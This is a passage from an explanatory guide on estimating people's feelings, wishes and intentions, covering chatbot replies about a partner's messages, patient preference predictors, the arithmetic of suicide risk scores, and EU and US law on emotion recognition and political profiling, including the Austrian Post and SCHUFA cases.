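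**Several readings and a suggestion to ask.** The chatbot might reply, "He's writing much less than usual. He could be annoyed or disappointed about Saturday, or just busy, and I can't tell which from these messages. You could say you're sorry about the trip and ask how he feels about it." For most chatbots today, this is the best of the four. It describes what the messages show, doesn't claim knowledge the chatbot lacks, and suggests that Leila ask Tom himself. Asking how he feels also avoids accusing him of being angry, since an accusation might annoy him even if he wasn't angry before.

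This kind of reply can become evasive if the chatbot presents every reading as equally likely when the evidence favours one. If Tom had written "Great, cancelled again", the chatbot should tell Leila that he sounds annoyed. If she insists on a number, it can explain that it has no tested figure for messages like these. If she has said she is afraid of how Tom behaves when he is angry, asking him may be dangerous. The chatbot should then put her safety before the estimate.

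Refusing to discuss Tom's feelings avoids a false claim about him, but it leaves Leila with her own overconfident guess and doesn't prompt her to ask him. Her question is an ordinary one about messages he sent her. The chatbot would be right to refuse if she wanted to know from the same messages whether Tom was secretly gay, or if she were his manager and wanted the odds that he was depressed. It could still help the manager ask Tom whether his workload was manageable, without estimating anything about his health.

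## Set a stricter test where the number decides someone's care

Leila can ask Tom how he feels, and a wrong guess about his anger would probably do no more than spoil their weekend. In medicine, a guess about a patient's mind can determine whether the patient lives. Doctors may have to choose treatment for a patient who can no longer say what she wants, or decide how to help someone who may be thinking of suicide. Researchers have built systems that give a probability in both situations, but the case for using one is much stronger when nobody can ask the patient.

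### What a silent patient would have wanted

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Doctors saved her life, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

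Whoever decides for S is usually supposed to choose what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their chosen representative or next of kin tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time across 2,595 pairs. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked the representative or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

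The following year, some of the same researchers proposed a statistical alternative, which Annette Rid and David Wendler developed in 2014 as the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, education and religion. When a patient lost the ability to decide, a program would estimate her wishes from the answers of people like her.

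Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that uses a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or recorded conversations with doctors. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how she would want others to reach the decision. Relatives could consult it, in effect as her digital twin, when she can't answer.

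### How accurate the predictors are

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, reports the first test of a machine-learning predictor. They used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer data on personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

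That figure should be compared with a baseline. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed 667 people aged 50 and over from the same Swiss survey, who had answered both for themselves and on their partner's behalf. The table compares their errors about their partners' wishes with the errors from assuming that everyone holds the most common wish.

| Treatment | Most common wish | Errors from assuming it for everyone | Partners who answered wrongly |
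|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation | Have it (63%) | 37% | 27% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | Accept it (59%) | 41% | 30% |
| Life-prolonging measures when recovery is unlikely | Forgo them (95%) | 5% | 8% |

Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about resuscitation 63% of the time, and the best model did about seven points better. It was wrong for about 29% of people, slightly more than the 27% of partners who answered wrongly. But that 27% doesn't include partners who said they had no idea, so the comparison depends on how researchers count those answers.

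The last row is closest to S's situation. Nearly everyone surveyed gave the same answer, so the base rate predicted people's wishes better than their own partners did. That base rate may not apply to S, who is much younger than the people surveyed, but a survey of people her age could show whether it does. A hospital might learn more from such a survey than from a language model trained on her emails.

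Tests have so far shown little about how well language models predict individuals' preferences. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given some of the choices patients had made between hypothetical treatments and predicted others with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues later explained in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences, and that it remained unclear whether such models could predict how individuals differ.

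The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports a higher figure for a prototype, which agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. The project page doesn't report how many people took part or how often guessing the most common answer would have been right. The system is also meant to help people think through their values. If participants saw its suggestion before they answered, some of the agreement may be due to the suggestion influencing their answers, as happened with film ratings.

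No test can check the prediction for S herself. As Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, even a patient who recovers may answer differently than she would have before her illness. They suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined cases, and on people who are about to lose the ability to decide. Some of those answers will change too. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody could have predicted.

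People's stated wishes can also rest on mistakes. Another analysis of the Swiss survey, *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, found that only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside hospital. Those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A predictor trained on these answers could be perfectly calibrated and still recommend resuscitation for a patient who would have refused it if she had known the odds. Developers should therefore tell survey participants the survival rates before asking what they want.

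### Whether a prediction respects her autonomy

Some critics would object to the demographic predictor even if it were accurate. They argue that a decision made for S should rest on her own reasons, not on the wishes of other young women. The objection is especially strong where race is involved. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A program that learned from such orders might predict that a Black woman wants resuscitation because other patients distrusted their doctors, even if she trusted hers.

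The personalised version partly answers this objection because it draws on what the patient herself wrote. Critics reply that a machine still can't appreciate her reasons, but Earp and colleagues point out that nobody demands this of relatives. If S had recently told her husband that she would refuse tube feeding, doctors would accept his report even if he had no idea why she felt that way. This is a good reply, but the husband would be repeating what S had said, whereas the model infers what she would have said. Its prediction therefore deserves only as much weight as its record on similar patients justifies.

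Marchegiani (2026), in *Proposing a Better AI‐Powered Solution to Predict Patients' Preferences*, argues that personalised predictors are either unhelpful or unnecessary. A predictor could be unnecessary if S's emails say plainly that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, because her family can read them. It could be unhelpful if the emails never touch on illness or dependence, because a model may have little to learn from. It would be most useful when hints are scattered over thousands of messages. Even then, it might help more by showing her relatives the relevant passages, so that they could judge whether she was joking.

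Patients may also care how others work out their wishes. S might have been happy for a program to use her conversations with her doctor but not her old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would ask people in advance whether they want a prediction and which data it may use. They list several options for patients who, like S, were never asked, including relying on relatives' consent, using only public information and making no prediction, but don't choose between them.

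### Whether relatives and doctors should see a percentage

The original 2007 proposal, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suggests telling doctors and relatives something like "90% of individuals like the patient want to be intubated". The family would still decide, but with less uncertainty and perhaps less guilt. This would be especially useful to S's husband and parents, who disagree and have no written instructions.

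The family may not feel free to decide. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the predictor works well, relatives and doctors might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it, rather than choose what seems best for the patient now. An accuracy of about 70% is far too low to create such an obligation, but relatives who see "70%" beside her name may still feel bound by it, particularly if they would have to explain a different choice to the rest of the family.

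Relatives seem to want predictions to inform their decisions, not dictate them. Of the 26 experienced decision-makers interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. The interviewees thought that relatives should control how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Their wish for control could conflict with the patient's wishes, because relatives are often overconfident about what the patient wants. In the Swiss survey, more than 80% of people thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. Out of three questions, those who said "very well" averaged about half a correct answer more than those who admitted knowing little.

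If the hospital shows a figure, it should describe the evidence behind it: "In a survey, about 63 in 100 people over 50 said they would want this. The survey doesn't reflect anything she told you." A figure near 50% would need further explanation, because it could mean either that the model has too little information about S or that S herself was torn, and her family might respond differently to each.

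### Suicide scores predict an act

When a doctor worries that a patient may be suicidal, the relevant inner state is whether the patient intends to end his life. Most predictors don't estimate this. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of programs that predicted death by suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. They excluded studies that measured only suicidal thoughts or relied on people's own reports.

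A 4% risk of suicide within a year is therefore not a 4% chance that the person intends to die. Someone with strong intentions now may never act on them, perhaps because treatment helps, while someone who honestly denies any intention may act months later. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, many people have no plan or intention even minutes before they act. A program that reads last year's medical records can't detect a state that changes so fast.

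### Why most flags are false

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, and a test flags 80% of those patients and correctly clears 90% of everyone else.

| | Will die by suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 4 | about 100 | about 104 |
| Cleared | 1 | about 895 | about 896 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

A flag raises a patient's estimated risk of dying by suicide that year nearly eightfold, from 0.5% to just under 4%, so the test has some value. But about 96% of the people it labels "high risk" will not die by suicide that year.

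This test flags 80% of true cases and 10% of other people, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a true case by eight. Spittal and colleagues calculated what a flag of that strength would mean in different groups.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 3.9% |
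| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 14% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 36% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 60% |

The higher figures are less useful than they look, because doctors most need to know the risk in the first days and weeks. About 2.1% of patients harm themselves in the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital, and among patients with the same flag, the figure would be only about 15%.

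The programs in the review were about as strong as this test, but most caught fewer cases. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, they caught 45% of suicides and cleared about 95% of other people. In the example, such a program would flag 52 people, about 2 of them correctly, and clear 3 of the 5 people who died. For self-harm, programs caught 82% of cases in studies that compared selected patients with selected controls, but only 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Studies with selected controls often contain as many cases as controls, which also makes a flag look far more reliable than it would be in a clinic.

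Critics of risk scores sometimes get the arithmetic wrong too. A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) says that because under 5% of positive results from suicide risk tools are correct, the tools "are wrong over 95% of the time". That error rate applies only to the people the tools flag. The test in the example is correct for 90% of all patients, but this doesn't show that it is useful, since predicting that nobody will die by suicide would be correct for 99.5%.

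### The English guidance and its critics

In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, published a guideline on self-harm, NG225. It tells staff not to use risk tools, scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NHS England's 2025 guidance extends this approach to all mental health practitioners in England and calls static risk categories unacceptable. Under this approach, staff should talk with patients about what makes them more or less safe, take urgent action if they need it, and write a safety plan with them.

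NHS England supports its position by noting that, of people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, 80% had been rated low or no risk at their last contact. Denying care to everyone with a low rating would therefore be dangerous, but the ratings could still contain some information about risk. If staff had rated 95% of patients low or no risk, for example, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, so their risk would be nearly five times that of the other patients.

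Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE reached firm conclusions after a review that included very little evidence. Spittal's much larger review has since supported the guideline, although only three of its 53 studies had a low risk of bias. Supporters of prediction can also point to an American study in which the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. If a service can give intensive help to only one patient in twenty, choosing by score would reach far more of the people who will die by suicide than choosing at random.

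Spittal and colleagues answer that the other half of the deaths would then occur among people who had missed out. For patients treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommend that everyone receive an assessment of their needs, treatment for any risks that can be changed, and proven aftercare, none of which requires a score. Their answer is weaker for a health service that wants to search a million records for people nobody has spoken to recently, because it can't offer everyone an appointment. Such a service might reasonably use a score to decide whom to phone first, provided that a low score never counts against someone who asks for help.

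Asking can also fail, because people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear of being sent to hospital. NHS England therefore tells staff not to take a denial at face value. Tom's "I'm just tired" was a good enough answer for Leila, but a nurse who hears something similar should keep talking. The nurse can't use a score to check whether the denial is honest, because the score predicts an act, not what the patient is thinking. Talking about suicide does not put the idea into someone's head, according to the guidance, and often brings relief, so the conversation can help the patient as well as inform the nurse.

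### What to settle before using the number

A hospital should first find out who would judge the matter without the system, and how well. For S, relatives would judge, and they are right about two-thirds of the time. Since they will remain involved, the most useful trial would compare relatives who see the prediction with relatives who don't, using patients who can still say what they want. For suicide risk, the clinician and the patient would judge. Research collected in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* found that most risk scales used after self-harm predicted no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

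As with Leila's choices, the probability needed to act depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If S's family believes that wrongly ending her feeding would be nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it, they should end it only if the chance that she would refuse it is above 90%. For a family who thought years of unwanted treatment would be as bad as wrongly ending feeding, the threshold would be 50%. No program can supply that ratio, but a system that prints "recommend withdrawal" relies on one that the family hasn't been shown.

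In the suicide example, whether a flag is worth acting on depends on what it leads to. If it leads to a friendly phone call, the service makes about 26 calls for each person who would otherwise have died, which may be well worth it even if few calls make a difference. If it leads to compulsory admission, the hospital detains 100 people who would have lived to reach 4 who would have died. The 4% is equally accurate in both cases, but "high risk" sounds more like a reason for admission than "4 in 100 patients with a record like this".

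Someone must also be able to contest the number, because events will rarely prove it wrong. If S's feeding stops, nobody will learn what she would have said. If staff watch a flagged patient closely and he survives, they can't tell whether their care saved him or the flag was false. A patient refused treatment because of a low score could disprove it only by coming to harm. S's relatives need to see which data the prediction used, so they can point out that she wrote a particular message at 19 or changed her mind after her grandmother's death. A patient with a suicide score needs to know that it exists, be able to correct the records behind it, and have a right to a full assessment whether the score is high or low.

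## Check what the law allows

People in the European Union already have some of the legal rights that a patient with a suicide score needs, such as the right to find out that the score exists and to correct the records behind it. Two EU laws matter most for numbers about inner states. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers information about any identifiable person. The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has special rules for systems that infer emotions. A well-calibrated system can break both laws, so good test results don't show that a number is legal.

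### The ban at work and in schools

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators cited "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems in a recital, a non-binding passage that explains a law's purpose. They noted that emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and within one person, much as Barrett and colleagues had argued. They also cited the imbalance of power between employers and staff, which would remain a problem even if the technology worked. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

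The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, but they show how regulators are likely to read it. The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't monitor its staff for stress or burnout and call that a medical use. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission also extends the ban to systems that infer intentions, although Article 5 mentions only emotions. An employer therefore shouldn't use a camera to estimate who intends to resign.

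Outside work and education, companies may use emotion recognition, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, document them, allow for human oversight and state their accuracy in the instructions. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations.

Only some of these rules apply in December 2026. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the duty to inform people followed on 2 August 2026, without delay, as the National Law Review stresses. The high-risk duties were due on the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies have a reason to launch before then, because systems already on the market will be exempt from those duties unless their design changes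 significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### An employee's voice and her emails

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban in Article 5 doesn't repeat this limit, but the Commission applies it there too, so whether a system is legal can depend on the source of its data.

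Suppose a call centre in Vienna wants to know how often its employee Petra gets angry at work. The table applies the Commission's examples as *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* (CMS) and *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describe them.

| What the system analyses | Position under the AI Act's emotion rules |
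|---|---|
| Petra's voice, for anger | Banned |
| Petra's typing rhythm, for anger | Banned |
| The wording of Petra's emails, for anger | Not covered |
| Customers' voices, for anger | Allowed, but the centre must inform them |
| Petra's face, for fatigue | Not covered, because fatigue is a physical state |

The legal difference between Petra's voice and her emails doesn't reflect how accurate the systems are. In the earlier tests, neither speech models nor text models matched people's own reports well enough to justify telling a manager that Petra is angry.

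A better defence of the distinction is that Petra can choose her words more easily than she can control her voice. But she can't do her job without writing emails, and her employer has the same power over her whether it analyses her emails or her voice. The centre could also transcribe her calls, score only the words and argue that it was analysing text. A court might reject that argument, or the Commission's whole reading, because the ban itself refers simply to inferring emotions.

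If the centre used the email system to evaluate Petra's performance or behaviour, the system would probably count as a high-risk employment system from December 2027. The GDPR already applies, so the centre needs a lawful reason to create the scores and must be open about them.

The guidelines also distinguish an expression from the emotion behind it. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the ban covers a system that concludes "the candidate is happy" but not one that only reports "the candidate is smiling". Canon's smile-operated doors would probably have been legal by this test. Amazon describes its emotion scores as judgements of how a face looks, but that wording is unlikely to protect an employer who uses "SAD, 96" to decide that Petra is unhappy.

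The emotion rules also don't cover a chatbot that reads only Tom's text messages, though the company running it still has duties under the GDPR.

### Austrian Post's guesses about voters

The clearest case on inferred beliefs concerns Austrian Post, which sold addresses to advertisers. According to a 2021 judgment by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007*, the company had estimated people's "party affinities" since 2017.

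Polling firms first asked anonymous participants about their age, education, income, place of residence and interest in election advertising. Austrian Post used the demographic facts to define marketing groups. It then combined the survey answers with regional election results to calculate how likely members of each group were to want advertising from each of five parties. Finally, without asking for their consent, it matched named people to the groups and gave each person a rating of very low, low, high or very high for each party.

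Austrian Post used the kind of demographic lookup table that beat the language models at predicting survey answers. It argued that its figures described anonymous groups and were at most a guess about any individual. It added that if the figures counted as personal data, publishing election results would also be illegal, because anyone could use those results to guess how a neighbour votes.

The court disagreed because Austrian Post's database, unlike published election results, put the group's probability beside a person's name. That made the figure information about that person, whether or not it was accurate. A developer therefore can't avoid the GDPR by pointing out that a system has only the group's base rate.

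The court also held that the ratings revealed political opinions, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data, like health and sexual orientation. Companies may process such data only on a few grounds, including explicit consent. Austrian Post argued that the people concerned had revealed nothing. The court rejected this argument because of the risk of discrimination, which people can face for political views that others only suspect they hold. Even a low rating counted as revealing a political opinion, because disliking a party or being indifferent to it is also a political attitude.

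In a separate case, a man sued Austrian Post for €1,000 because it had linked him to a political party. SCL's *CJEU rules that mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise* reports that he claimed great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, although the company had not passed his rating to anyone else. The EU Court of Justice ruled in May 2023 that breaking the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant has to show that the breach caused actual damage, which can include distress. The damage doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness, according to the Court's *Press Release No 72/23* (2023). The Court left national courts to decide the amount of compensation and didn't rule on whether the ratings themselves were legal.

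The regulator fined Austrian Post €18 million in October 2019 for the affinities and for using data on parcels and house moves in marketing. According to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, a lower court discontinued the case, the Supreme Administrative Court revived it, and the lower court set the fine at €16 million in December 2024. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court reduced the fine to €13 million but upheld the finding that the company had unlawfully profiled about 2.2 million people.

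Austrian Post's data protection staff had reviewed the affinities beforehand. According to the court's official summary, *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007*, the staff wrongly concluded that the figures were not personal data, so they never considered whether the figures were sensitive. The court counted the review in the company's favour when it set the fine, but still found the company grossly negligent.

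### When a probability counts as a decision

Under EU law, companies that produce scores can't always rely on the common defence that their customers make the decisions. The GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. The Court held that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rules by leaving the last step to the lender, which might know little about how the score was calculated.

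The ruling concerned credit, but the reasoning could apply to personality scores. Suppose a recruitment company uses job applicants' essays to estimate how likely each applicant is to be above average in conscientiousness, and employers reject almost everyone whose score is below 40%. The recruitment company would probably count as making the decision, even if it labels the score "advisory". It would need the applicant's explicit consent, a law that allows the decision, or a good argument that the decision is necessary for a contract. In most cases it would also have to offer human review and a chance to contest the result. If employers often interview and hire people with low scores, the ruling probably wouldn't apply, so the company needs to know how employers use the scores.

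In February 2025 the Court explained what people can ask for after such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the business now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the two sides' interests.

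This is hard for a company that gets its scores from a language model, because the model's explanation of its reasoning may not describe what produced the score. The company could instead change one fact at a time and record how the score changes, as the booking app's developer could with Maya's profile.

People may still find it hard to check the statistics behind a score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* describes a June 2026 judgment that the macroeconomic statistics a credit agency uses in its scores are not personal data by themselves. So an applicant may be entitled to an explanation of her score, but not to the statistics she would need to recalculate it.

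### Whether a guess can be inaccurate

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose for which an organisation uses it, but how this applies to a probability is unclear. Suppose 30% of people in a marketing group want advertising from a political party, compared with 12% of the whole population, and a company rates everyone in the group "high" for that party. The group includes Mr Berger, who detests the party.

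On one reading, his entry is accurate because it correctly records an estimate based on his group. The British data protection regulator takes roughly this view in its guidance on AI. It advises organisations to label predictions as statistically informed guesses so that nobody mistakes them for facts, and it doesn't expect every prediction to be right. A 2017 ruling by the EU Court of Justice offers some support. The Court reasoned that a candidate's wrong exam answers are not inaccurate data, because an exam is meant to record what the candidate knew at the time.

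On the other reading, the company keeps the entry to decide how to treat Mr Berger, so the entry is inaccurate if it misrepresents him. He should then be able to have it corrected by saying what he thinks of the party. The Austrian judgment helps this argument because the court recognised that a mistaken guess can harm someone as much as a fact can. But the court decided only that a wrong estimate is still personal data, not whether it breaches the duty of accuracy.

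The first reading, on which an entry is accurate if it is a sound estimate, suits probabilities better, provided that the entry states the 30% and where it came from. The word "high" on its own hides the fact that most people in the group don't want the advertising. This reading limits companies more than it seems to, because a system whose 70% claims prove true only 40% of the time is recording inaccurate data. That conclusion doesn't seem to appear in any leading ruling yet. Once Mr Berger has told the company his views, the old figure is out of date on either reading, because the company now has much better evidence than his demographic group.

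### American law

The United States has no general federal ban on inferring emotions at work, but it has long restricted attempts to detect dishonesty there. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors, including devices that analyse stress in the voice. An AI system that scored job applicants' honesty from their voices might well fall under the Act.

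The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports on people's character and personal characteristics that companies sell for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs, so it could apply to a personality score that a vendor sells to employers. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", and people can dispute mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims about what a product can do, and warned in 2023 that this includes unsupported claims about the accuracy of biometric technology.

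Illinois requires employers to explain how AI will analyse a video interview and to get the applicant's consent first. California's privacy law counts inferences about someone's preferences, attitudes and psychological trends as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile. Rules the state approved in 2025 add notice, explanation and opt-out rights, with some exceptions, when automated systems make significant decisions. They apply only if the system replaces or nearly replaces human judgement, which may be a narrower test than the one in the SCHUFA case. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

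A New York law in force since November 2025 requires some inference about inner states. Companies that offer AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer those users to crisis services. The law sets no minimum accuracy for the detection.

### Whether any rule requires calibration

None of these laws expressly requires stated probabilities to be calibrated. The GDPR comes closest in a recital, under which organisations that profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. A badly calibrated system is hard to reconcile with that, but recitals aren't binding. The German provision at issue in the SCHUFA case required a scientifically recognised statistical method for credit scores, but the EU Court of Justice seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law.

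When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, providers will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state how they measured it. They could still report only the share of faces or voices a system labels correctly. A buyer couldn't work out from that figure how likely a caller with a frustration score of 0.68 is to report being frustrated.

Buyers who need calibrated probabilities can require them in their contracts. A call centre could specify a test on at least 1,000 callers who agree to report their feelings. The share who say they were frustrated would have to be within five percentage points of the average stated probability, both overall and in each band of scores large enough to check. The call centre should also require a better Brier score than predicting the base rate for every caller would achieve.
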